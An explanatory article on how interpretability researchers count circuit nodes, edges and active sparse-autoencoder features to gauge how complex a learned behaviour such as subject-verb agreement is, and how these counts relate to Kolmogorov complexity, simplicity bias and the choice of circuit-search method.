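# Circuit size and active feature counts as measures of how complex a learned behaviour is

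## What are circuits and active features, and how are they counted?

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs. For some behaviours, researchers can now list the units inside the network that produce them. If training favours simple mechanisms, the length of such a list might indicate which behaviours, and perhaps which goals, training favours. The length depends heavily on what is counted, and research groups count different things.

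Much of the counting has used subject-verb agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet", a language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compare such sentences with versions like "The key on the cabinet", which needs "is". Since the two differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, any difference in what happens inside the network comes from that. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use nearly the same sentence and break the task into three steps. The network must detect that "keys" is plural, carry that information to the position just before the verb, and there rank the plural verb above the singular.

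### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Because the layers only ever add, the vector at any depth is a running sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, and researchers call it the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step at layer $i$ as

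$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $\mathbf{m}$ the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes how much to draw on each earlier token, which gives its attention pattern, and then copies over a transformed version of the information there. In the example, some head has to move "plural" from "keys" to "cabinet". The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes a few thousand numbers from the residual stream, one per neuron, sets the negative ones to roughly zero, and adds a weighted mixture of the rest back into the stream. Training sets the strengths of all these connections, which are called the network's weights. At the last position, the network turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for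 every possible next token. In the example, we track the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

Yao and colleagues used pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. Any count of the parts involved in agreement is therefore out of a total of 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons.

Counting neurons can be a misleading measure of complexity because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) treat this mismatch as a major obstacle to understanding a network's computations through its neurons. It also complicates counting, because one concept may appear as many neurons, each of which may also serve concepts unrelated to the behaviour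 being studied. How much this matters in practice is disputed, since Arora and colleagues get lists of neurons about as short as lists of the learned features described below.

### Circuits and ablation

A network's computation can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are units, such as attention heads, neurons or learned features, and whose edges are connections between units. A circuit is a subgraph that still reproduces the network's behaviour on a given task after researchers switch off the rest of the network. Circuit size is the number of nodes or the number of edges in the circuit. These counts can differ a lot, so a reported size is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

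Ablating a unit means switching it off by setting its activation (the number it outputs) to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on some other input. The choice of value determines what the circuit has to contain. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the average over the agreement sentences. This removes only what varies between the sentences and keeps what they share, such as the fact that a verb is due, so the circuit can omit the components that signal this without performing worse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, average over general training text instead, which also removes what the sentences share. Tigges and colleagues insert values from the twin sentence, so everything outside the circuit behaves as if the subject were "key", and the circuit must still produce "are".

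Two scores grade the result. Let $m$ be the average logit gap between the right and the wrong verb over a set of test sentences. Write $M$ for the whole model, $C$ for the circuit running with everything else ablated, $M \setminus C$ for the model with only the circuit ablated, and $\emptyset$ for the model with every unit ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{circuit completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

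Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit keeps on its own, ideally 1. Circuit completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is ablated, ideally 0. In an invented example, the whole model favours the right verb by 3.5, and the fully ablated model favours it by 0.5. The circuit alone reaches 2.9, so its faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. With only the circuit ablated, the model favours the right verb by 0.8, so circuit completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / 3.0 = 0.1.

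The second score, circuit completeness, is needed because networks can have redundant parts. Suppose two heads each carry the plural signal and either would be enough. A circuit with only one of them can score close to 1 on faithfulness. But ablating that head leaves the other working, so completeness also stays close to 1, and the low node count has missed one of the two heads. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, which is no better than falling short. Yao and colleagues found neurons near the output that push against the correct verb, and a circuit that omits such neurons can outperform the full model.

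A circuit's size should also be reported with its faithfulness. Marks and colleagues drew one agreement circuit with 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand, but its faithfulness was 0.21. To get comparable sizes, researchers usually fix a target and look for the smallest circuit that meets it. Tigges and colleagues look for the fewest edges that preserve 80% of performance, and Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that reduces the task's prediction error to a set level.

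For pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues ended up with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly when it is plural. A head in layer 13 carries the signal to the last word, and eight neurons in the two final layers act on the choice of verb. The team graded this circuit with two relatives of the scores above, because for a single component it is hard to say what "everything else" should include. The measurements run as follows, with the gap now in log probabilities:

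- On the original sentences the model's gap is +3.48. With the circuit's units set to their averages it falls to +0.76, so 78% of the preference disappears. They call this necessity. If the fully ablated model had no preference at all, it would correspond to a circuit completeness of 0.22.
- With the units set to their values from the twin sentence, the gap swings to −2.29, where the twin sentence itself gives −3.48. That is 83% of the possible swing, which they call sufficiency. It differs from faithfulness in that the rest of the model stays on.

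Nineteen units is a very small share of more than 130,000, but it counts only one route. Yao and colleagues point out that a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal, and they excluded the first layer's MLP because ablating it breaks the whole model.

### Dictionaries of features

If superposition is the trouble with neurons, one remedy is to learn better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the form Marks and colleagues use, a vector $\mathbf{x}$ from inside the model becomes

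$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a feature, a fixed direction that the dictionary has learned, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly it is present. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the error, the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the sum does not reproduce. Their dictionaries hold 64 times as many features as $\mathbf{x}$ has entries. Training minimises the size of the error plus a penalty on the total activation, which drives nearly all the $f_i$ to zero on any given token. Their agreement circuits for the small model Pythia-70M included features that detect the subject's grammatical number, features that mark the start of a phrase modifying the subject, and features that promote one verb form.

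The active feature count, or L0, is the number of $f_i$ that are not zero on a given token. Papers normally report its average over a large sample of text. A circuit is supposed to contain only the units that matter for the behaviour under study, but L0 includes every active feature. On the token "cabinet", for example, it includes any active features that concern furniture and have no bearing on the verb.

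An SAE describes what the network holds at one point but not how the next MLP transforms it. A transcoder fills that gap. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a wide, sparse substitute for a single MLP:

$$\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

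Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of feature activations. The transcoder differs from an SAE only in its target, which is the MLP's output for a given input rather than the input itself. L0 means the same thing for both.

This makes links between features easy to compute. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it switches on, and a decoder vector, which it writes into the residual stream. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. If the activation is 2.0 and the dot product is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. For another input, the activation might be 0.5 and the contribution 0.15, but the dot product would still be 0.3 because it depends only on the trained dictionaries.

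Researchers partly choose L0, because a higher sparsity penalty makes fewer features fire but worsens the reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because that gave graphs people could read. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to all later ones. Their largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and an average L0 of 88, while their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features and an average L0 of 235. For the larger model, they raised the penalty as the dictionary grew, since L0 otherwise grew with it.

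### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph uses transcoder features to trace a model's output on one prompt back through the features that led to it. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues run the prompt through the model and record its internal values. They then replace the MLPs with transcoder features and add back any difference from the MLPs' output as error nodes, so that the modified network gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Next they freeze the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their recorded values. This makes the effects of features on one another linear, so the input to any feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

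The nodes of the finished graph are the active features at each position, the input tokens, the error nodes and the candidate next tokens. An open-source package, *circuit-tracer*, computes such graphs for models that already have transcoders. Because attention is frozen, the count can miss features that influence where a head attends. For example, a graph for "The keys on the cabinet" could show that a head carried "plural" over from "keys", but not why the head attended to "keys".

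Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The procedure takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges so that those coming into each node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The entries of $B$ that end at the output give each node's influence on the answer. By default, pruning keeps the top-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of that influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold.

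The number of nodes in a pruned graph depends heavily on the node threshold. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the model completes an acronym. With the same model, prompt and dictionary, the graph has 236 nodes at a threshold of 0.95, 137 at 0.9, 55 at the default of 0.8, and 27 at 0.7. They call their thresholds arbitrary and say they set them by hand to keep the important paths while leaving a graph that a person can take in. That seems reasonable for reading a graph, but a node count reported without the threshold is close to useless as a measure of complexity.

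"Completeness" means different things for attribution graphs and circuits. In the same example, the graph's completeness score fell from 0.87 to 0.58 as the nodes fell from 236 to 27. This score measures how much of the influence runs through features rather than error nodes, with pruned nodes counted as errors, so higher is better. Higher is also better for the replacement score, a stricter measure. For circuit completeness, Arora and colleagues and *RelP* (2025), which introduced a method for scoring how much each unit matters, both give 0 as the ideal, so a score of 0.05 is excellent for a circuit but very poor for an attribution graph. Arora and colleagues also use the word in a third sense, for importance scores that add up to the same total at every layer.

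### One token, one prompt or a whole task

A last kind of count is available only in models built for it. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, train weight-sparse models, in which almost all weights are fixed at zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. Each edge in their circuits is a single non-zero weight. Their tasks come from Python code, so there is no agreement circuit to compare. They do trace in full how one model closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges. This count would be less informative in an ordinary network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight there can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

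| Source | Nodes | Number reported | What it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Attention heads, whole MLPs | Fewest edges that keep 80% of performance | A task |
| Yao and colleagues | Neurons, attention heads | Nodes | A task |
| Marks and colleagues | SAE features, error nodes | Nodes above an effect threshold | A task, averaged over sentences |
| Ameisen and colleagues, L0 | Transcoder features | Active features | One token, averaged over much text |
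| Ameisen and colleagues, graphs | Transcoder features, tokens, error nodes, outputs | Nodes left after pruning | One prompt |
| Gao and colleagues | Neurons, attention channels, reads from and writes to the residual stream | Non-zero weights | A task, averaged over 20 tasks |

Counts that look alike can follow different rules. Gao and colleagues count a neuron that reads one entry of the residual stream and writes to one entry as three nodes and two edges, because they also count the read and the write as nodes. Yao and colleagues would count the same neuron as one node. Papers also differ in how they treat token positions. Arora and colleagues count a neuron at "keys" and the same neuron at "cabinet" as two nodes, while Gao and colleagues keep or delete a node at all positions at once, so it counts once however long the text is.

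A circuit for a single prompt includes components that a circuit for a task leaves out. A graph for the prompt "The keys on the cabinet" will contain features that respond to those particular words. A task circuit averages over many sentences with different nouns, so a unit that matters only for "keys" has a small average effect and tends to fall below the threshold. Marks and colleagues found that components in the early layers mostly handle specific tokens, which may not recur in the held-out test sentences, so they measure faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards. Their node count therefore covers what agreement sentences share and largely excludes the vocabulary a model needs before it can apply the rule to any one of them.

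## Does a small circuit mean a simple function?

Yao and colleagues found 19 units that account for most of one model's preference for the right verb. Agreement could be simple in three senses: the rule may be short to state, it may take little computation to carry out, or one network may carry it out with few parts. A count of units measures only the last of these. Computer science has exact definitions for the other two, and we can use them to work out how much we can learn about the rule itself from a parts count.

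### From small circuits to short descriptions

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. For a function, it is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print it. A sequence of a million coin flips almost always has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the sequence can print it.

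An object's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts it by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The constant hardly matters for large objects but can outweigh everything else for small ones. Musat (2026) notes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that on finite data one could choose the language to suit any notion of simplicity. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use stand-ins in experiments, such as how well a string compresses.

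The usual measure of the amount of work is the size of a Boolean circuit. The circuit passes $n$ input bits through gates, each of which reads two bits and outputs one. There are sixteen possible kinds of gate, because a gate outputs 0 or 1 for each of the four combinations it can read. These include AND and XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two bits is 1. The Boolean circuit size of a function is the number of gates (called nodes so far) in the smallest circuit that computes it.

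A circuit is also a description of the function, because one can write it down as a list of gates. For each gate the list records its kind, which takes 4 bits, and the sources of its two inputs. Each source is either one of the $n$ input bits or one of the $s$ gates, so naming it takes $\log_2(s+n)$ bits. The whole list takes about

$$s\,\bigl(2\log_2(s+n)+4\bigr)\ \text{bits.}$$

Adding a fixed program that reads and evaluates such lists gives a complete program for the function. A function with a small circuit therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, at most slightly more than this figure.

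The formula also shows that few functions have small circuits. A function of 10 bits is determined by its truth table, which lists the output for each of the 1,024 possible inputs, so there are $2^{1024}$ such functions. At 62 gates the formula gives 1,013 bits, so at most $2^{1013}$ circuits of that size exist, enough for about one function in 1,950. Nearly all 10-bit functions therefore need at least 63 gates, the size at which the formula passes 1,024 bits. A sharper count, which accounts for the many orders in which the same gates can be listed, raises this minimum above 80.

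A chain of nine XOR gates computes parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the ten bits are 1. No circuit can do it with fewer, because combining ten inputs two at a time takes at least nine gates. Describing the circuit takes 112 bits, compared with 1,024 for the truth table. The table has as many ones as zeros, like a typical run of coin flips, so the balance of outputs doesn't show that the rule is short.

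The count of 9 depends on allowing XOR as a gate. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, counts only AND, OR and NOT gates. One XOR usually takes four of those, so the same function takes 36 gates. This problem is much worse in neural networks, where a single neuron computes a weighted sum of thousands of numbers. Yao and colleagues' 19 units therefore shouldn't be counted as 19 gates, and any description of them has to include their weights.

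### Short rules that need large circuits

The inference does not run backwards. A short rule can require an enormous circuit if carrying it out means applying it many times.

Conway's Game of Life is a standard example. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. A few lines of code can run these rules for any number of steps. A circuit has no loops, so it needs separate gates for every update. A 100 by 100 grid run for 1,000 steps takes ten million updates, and so at least ten million gates. Running it for 10,000 steps instead makes the circuit ten times larger but adds only one digit to the program.

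*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an Alignment Research Center report on how to get an AI system to report what it knows, gives an example of a model that is very large but easy to describe. In the report's setting, a predictor forecasts what a camera will show, and a reporter answers questions by reading the predictor's internal state. The report considers several penalties that might favour an honest reporter over one that says whatever a human observer would believe, and looks for a case that defeats each. One penalty would fail if the predictor's model of the world were very large, and another if it were very easy to describe. A low-level model of physics can be both, because all the atoms follow the same few laws but the number of variables and dependencies is huge. An appendix works through a Game of Life world to make the setting precise. The report's models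 are networks of probabilistic variables, not Boolean circuits, but they have the same gap between description length and size.

Ten million gates is the size of the obvious circuit. A cleverer circuit might skip steps, and mathematicians cannot currently prove that none does. The counting argument provides an example with a provable minimum size. A short program can go through the 10-bit truth tables in order, try every circuit of up to 62 gates on each, and print the first table that no such circuit matches. The program would never finish in practice, but its output needs at least 63 gates by construction. With two numbers changed, the same program prints a 20-bit function that needs about 31,000 gates.

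Jacot concludes that a learner that always picked the smallest circuit fitting its data would have much of the power of one that picked the shortest program. It would fall behind mainly on tasks where the program's running time is much greater than its length.

The problem arises in an ordinary transformer because its layers run once each, in order. If a behaviour applies one rule five times in succession, the network needs units for that rule in several layers, and each copy adds to the circuit's size. Repeating a rule across token positions needs no extra copies, because the same weights act at every position. Gao and colleagues count a unit once for all positions, which is closer to measuring the length of a description. Arora and colleagues count it separately at each position, which is closer to measuring the amount of computation. For a behaviour that repeats one step at every word,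 the two rules could give very different totals for the same mechanism. A large count is therefore weak evidence that the underlying rule is complex.

### Fast answers that take a long description

Pressure to use little computation can also produce something that runs quickly but needs a long description. A lookup table, which stores an answer for every input, is the extreme case.

The issue came up in a debate about speed priors, which are rules for preferring models that compute quickly, set before any data come in. The report on eliciting latent knowledge considered penalising computation time, in the hope that looking up what the predictor already knows would take less computation than simulating a human. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a forum post written in response, argues that a strong enough penalty on running time or on circuit depth (the number of gates on the longest path from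 input to output) selects a table that memorises everything and is useless for any input outside it. The post also gives a milder case, in which a model learns to simulate spheres bouncing in a box from training data where they mostly hit their near neighbours. The fastest model checks only for collisions between neighbours, so it fails once the spheres mix. A model chosen for its short description would check every pair.

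A commenter objected that tables are not always the fastest option. Finding one entry among $N$ takes a depth of roughly $\log_2 N$, while returning the last bit of the input takes almost none. Similarly, a balanced tree of XOR gates computes the parity of ten bits at a depth of four, which is less than a general-purpose table with 1,024 entries needs. The reply in the thread was that realistic tasks are rarely so shallow, which seems fair, but it limits the claim about tables to hard tasks.

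The distinction between depth and size matters more when we measure complexity by counting parts. A lookup table is shallow but wide. By repeatedly using one input bit to choose between two smaller tables, one can build a table for any 10-bit function with fewer than 800 gates, but that is still far more than the 9 gates parity needs. A penalty on the number of gates would therefore favour a smaller circuit over the table wherever the function has structure to exploit. *Musings on the Speed Prior* makes a similar point. It describes the number of gates as a type of description length, so a preference for small circuits already includes a preference for simplicity. In the spheres example, it predicts that a circuit-size prior would handle collisions at new positions within a region, though not necessarily long-range collisions.

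Counting nodes or edges is a safer way to measure complexity than timing a computation, but a small lookup table still gets a low count. If a behaviour only has to handle a dozen distinct inputs, memorising the dozen answers may take fewer parts than implementing the general rule.

### Do networks favour simple functions?

If training favoured functions with short descriptions, one might expect the behaviours it produces to have small circuits. A theory of this possible preference concerns the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and the question is how unevenly the settings are spread across functions.

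Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, draw weights at random and ask how probable each function is. They apply a general bound on simple maps:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. If $a$ were 1, making a function's description 20 bits longer would lower the upper bound on its probability by a factor of about a million. Such bounds hold because, given a description of the map, a code of about 3 bits is enough to identify a function that comes up an eighth of the time. A function with no short description therefore cannot be frequent.

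The argument applies only if the map from weights to functions is easy to describe compared with its typical output, and if there are many weight settings per function. Neural networks meet both conditions. But as Valle Pérez and colleagues say, the argument does not prove that a map is biased, only what form any bias must take, so they tested for bias in a network with 7 input bits, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and one output bit. This network can compute almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions. In a sample of 100 million random weight settings, some functions came up many times, which would essentially never happen if all functions were equally likely. All the high-probability functions had truth tables that compress well. By extending a fitted curve, the team estimated that the functions' probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude.

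A truth table also compresses well if it is nearly all zeros or nearly all ones, so the bias could be partly a preference for functions that almost always give the same answer. Mingard and colleagues pursue this in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), where low entropy means that the table is mostly zeros or mostly ones. Such a preference would not favour parity, which is short to describe but balanced, with equal numbers of zeros and ones. It also does not explain the whole bias, because when Valle Pérez and colleagues trained small networks on balanced target functions, the networks still made more errors on the more complex functions.

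More recent criticism concerns the use of simplicity to explain generalisation. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) responds to Mingard and colleagues (2025), who argue that a built-in bias towards simple functions, matched to the structure of real data, would help explain why deep networks generalise. It replies that any predictor that can be run corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, and so has some simplicity bias. On this view, finding that networks prefer simple functions is informative only to the extent that the measure of simplicity has independent support. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds that classical learning theory has a notion of simplicity for whole classes of models and a proof linking it to generalisation, whereas the newer accounts apply simplicity to individual models and have no such proof. It also reports an argument that the bias towards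 simple functions comes from the ReLU activation function and suits images much better than tabular data.

These objections don't undermine the measurements on small networks, but those measurements don't count the parts a network uses. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied their networks' outputs and did not search for circuits inside them. The closest they came to counting parts was counting the operations in a minimised Boolean formula for each function, and functions with short formulas did tend to be more probable. But the formula depends only on the function, and a network could compute the same function with 5 of its 80 hidden neurons or with all of them.

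A small circuit is only loosely connected to the theory. It implies that the function has a short description, which raises the upper limit on how probable the function can be under random weights but does not make it probable. Applying this bound to trained networks requires assuming that gradient descent samples more or less evenly from the weight settings that fit the data, an assumption Valle Pérez and colleagues call informal.

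Two newer results connect simplicity with the size of a network's weights, which training often pushes down. Jacot studies networks in which each layer adds to a running sum, as in a transformer, and defines $R$ as a weighted total of the absolute values of the weights. Such a network can be pruned to roughly $R^2/\epsilon^2$ connections while changing its output by no more than $\epsilon$, so a low $R$ guarantees a small circuit. Jacot also shows that a function with small circuits can be computed by a network with a fairly low $R$. However, minimising $R$ only guarantees a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest possible size. If 100 gates are enough, the guaranteed circuit could have as many as 10,000, ignoring constants. Whether ordinary training reaches a low $R$ is an open question.

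Musat's result instead concerns description length in networks that run the same layer repeatedly. For these, the smallest weight norm that suffices for a function grows in proportion to $K/\log_2 K$, where $K$ is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The logarithm has the same origin as the one in the gate formula, since specifying the position of each non-zero weight takes extra bits. The result depends on loops, because a network that can reuse a layer needs to encode a repeated rule only once. The theorem covers only the best possible weights, in the limit of very complex functions, and Musat says that language models helped extensively in constructing the proofs. His partial results on random weights are negative. In very wide looped networks, random sampling gives either almost no networks with small weights or almost only networks that never output anything. None of this shows that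 the weights training finds in an ordinary, unlooped language model form a small circuit when the function is simple.

### A circuit covers only its task

So far "the function" has meant the output for every possible input. Interpretability researchers test a circuit on a set of sentences, so the function in question is the model's behaviour on inputs of that kind, which can be much simpler than its behaviour on all inputs.

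Suppose a task uses ten-bit inputs whose last eight bits are always 0. A single XOR gate then computes the parity correctly, although ten-bit parity in general needs nine. Someone who saw only those inputs would report a circuit of size 1 and couldn't tell from the task that the full function needs a larger one. Jacot's definition makes this dependence on the inputs explicit by taking the smallest circuit whose average error over a stated input distribution stays below a stated level. In Tigges and colleagues' search, the 80% target corresponds to the error level and the sentence pairs correspond to the distribution.

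In sentences built like "The keys on the cabinet", the subject is always the second word. A mechanism that copies the second word's grammatical number to the verb gets all of these right but gets "Near the cabinets, the key" wrong. A model may well have further machinery for finding the subject in sentences like the latter, but testing it only on the first kind would not reveal that machinery. Marks and colleagues ablate with averages over the test sentences, which can further reduce what the circuit has to compute, because the averages can supply the subject's position if the model represents it.

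The test set also limits how much complexity can be measured. For 100 sentences with two possible verbs each, 100 bits are enough to record every right answer. If a circuit has to be right on every input, adding new kinds of sentence can enlarge the smallest sufficient circuit but never shrink it. The circuit found for subject-verb agreement might therefore have fewer nodes than the circuit for another behaviour only because its test sentences were more alike.

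## How much does circuit size depend on the search procedure and the prompts?

To measure a circuit's size, researchers first have to search for the circuit, and the search may return one that is larger than necessary. Many groups have tested their searches on indirect object identification. In this task, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". For this task in GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports circuits of 3 to about 2,200 edges, out of roughly 32,500 in the model.

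### Ranking edges by attribution

Ablating an edge and rerunning the model is the most direct test of whether the edge matters. ACDC, an early automated method, does this edge by edge, and took about five hours to process 200 example sentences on GPT-2 small. Most groups now use an approximation that scores every edge at once. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced a common version, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024).

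Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, apply it to our sentence, "The keys on the cabinet", and its twin with "key". For an edge from unit $i$ to unit $j$, the score is

$$s_{i\to j} = \Delta\mathbf{h}_i \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\nabla_{\mathbf{h}_j}\, m\!\left(\tilde{\mathbf{x}} + \tfrac{k}{T}(\mathbf{x}-\tilde{\mathbf{x}})\right)$$

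Here $\Delta\mathbf{h}_i$ is the difference between unit $i$'s output on the original sentence and its output on the twin. The gradient is how fast the logit gap $m$ between "are" and "is" changes with the input to unit $j$. EAP-IG averages this gradient over $T$ points on the line from the twin's token vectors $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ to the original's $\mathbf{x}$. Kisako and colleagues use five points.

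Averaging the gradients matters because a network's response can level off. In an invented example with single numbers instead of vectors, unit $i$'s output differs by 2.0 between the sentences, and the gradients at the five points are 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.2, so the edge scores 2.0 × 0.2 = 0.4. A single gradient taken close to the original sentence would give this useful edge a score of zero.

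To measure circuit size from these scores, researchers average each edge's score over all the example sentences and rank the edges. They then look for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness on held-out sentences. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give 80% or more as the usual target. Tigges and colleagues used this kind of search to find their agreement circuits.

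The result can only be as good as the ranking, and each score estimates the effect of one edge with the rest of the model in place. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compares circuits of around 250 edges for subject-verb agreement. The circuit from an older method without the averaging overlapped more with the circuit from direct ablation than the EAP-IG circuit did, yet it was much less faithful, probably because it lacked one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP. If a crucial edge is ranked low, a search that goes strictly by rank must first include every edge above it, and all of them count towards the circuit's size.

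Two attribution methods can also select different units for a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with RelP on the same tasks and models, measuring overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. With attention heads and MLPs as the units, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a higher average overlap, 0.56.

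### Learning which edges to cut

Instead of ranking edges, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train a circuit by gradient descent. Every edge gets a mask $z$ between 0 and 1. At 1, the receiving unit gets the sender's real output, and at 0 it gets the sender's output on a corrupted sentence, such as one with different names. In between, it gets a blend:

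$$y_i = f_i\Bigl(\sum_{j}\bigl[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Training changes only the masks and leaves the model's weights frozen. It minimises the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. A further loss term pushes the share of cut edges towards a target that rises during training. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each node a mask, because it was hard to remove enough edges with edge masks alone. At the end, masks above a threshold such as 0.5 become 1, the rest become 0, and the edges left at 1 form the circuit. Because the masks are trained together, the method accounts for how edges combine, unlike attribution scores.

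Edge Pruning's advantage over ACDC and attribution depends on how varied the sentences are. On indirect-object sentences built from a single template, it did about as well as both at moderate circuit sizes and slightly better at small ones. With 30 templates, it matched the faithfulness of ACDC's circuit using 2.65 times fewer edges. Edge Pruning had removed 98.8% of the edges and ACDC 96.8%, leaving roughly 390 and 1,040 edges respectively.

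That ratio applies at one level of faithfulness, which may not be high. In another comparison, with 96.6% of edges removed, ACDC's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.92, worse than the 0.69 from guessing evenly between the two names. At the same size, Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25, and the older attribution method's had 3.47.

The training objective also changes circuit size. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on the indirect-object task with its original objective, which trains the circuit to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token, and the circuits averaged 499 edges. When the objective rewarded only the right answer, they averaged 320 edges and were slightly more accurate. On a task about completing code documentation, the average fell from 3,428 edges with the original objective to 1,749 with the narrower one. The larger circuits presumably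 include edges unrelated to the choice between the two answers, so an objective limited to that choice is better suited to measuring the complexity of one behaviour.

### Why a reported size is an upper bound

If a search finds a working circuit with 390 edges, the smallest working circuit has at most 390, but it could have only 100. Proving that 390 is the minimum would require showing that every smaller set of edges fails, and a graph with 32,500 edges has $2^{32{,}500}$ subsets.

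Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, cites Adolfi and colleagues (2025) for the result that finding a minimal circuit is computationally intractable, meaning that no practical algorithm can be expected to solve the problem in general. Results of this kind concern the worst case, so particular networks may be easier. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit is known in advance, and it recovered both circuits exactly. Nobody knows the correct circuit in advance for a trained language model, so the same check isn't possible there.

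Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary searches can leave circuits considerably larger than necessary. They ran a mask-learning method called DiscoGP 20 times on each of nine tasks, starting from different random masks, then repeated the runs with an added penalty for reusing edges from circuits already found. The circuits were smaller on average in all nine tasks, even though the penalty steered the search away from edges known to work. The average fell from 987 edges to 929 for indirect objects, and from 570 to 384 for one agreement task. Accuracy fell by up to two percentage points. The penalty also acts as a further push towards fewer edges, which may explain much of the reduction, but the original search could still have dropped many edges with little loss of accuracy.

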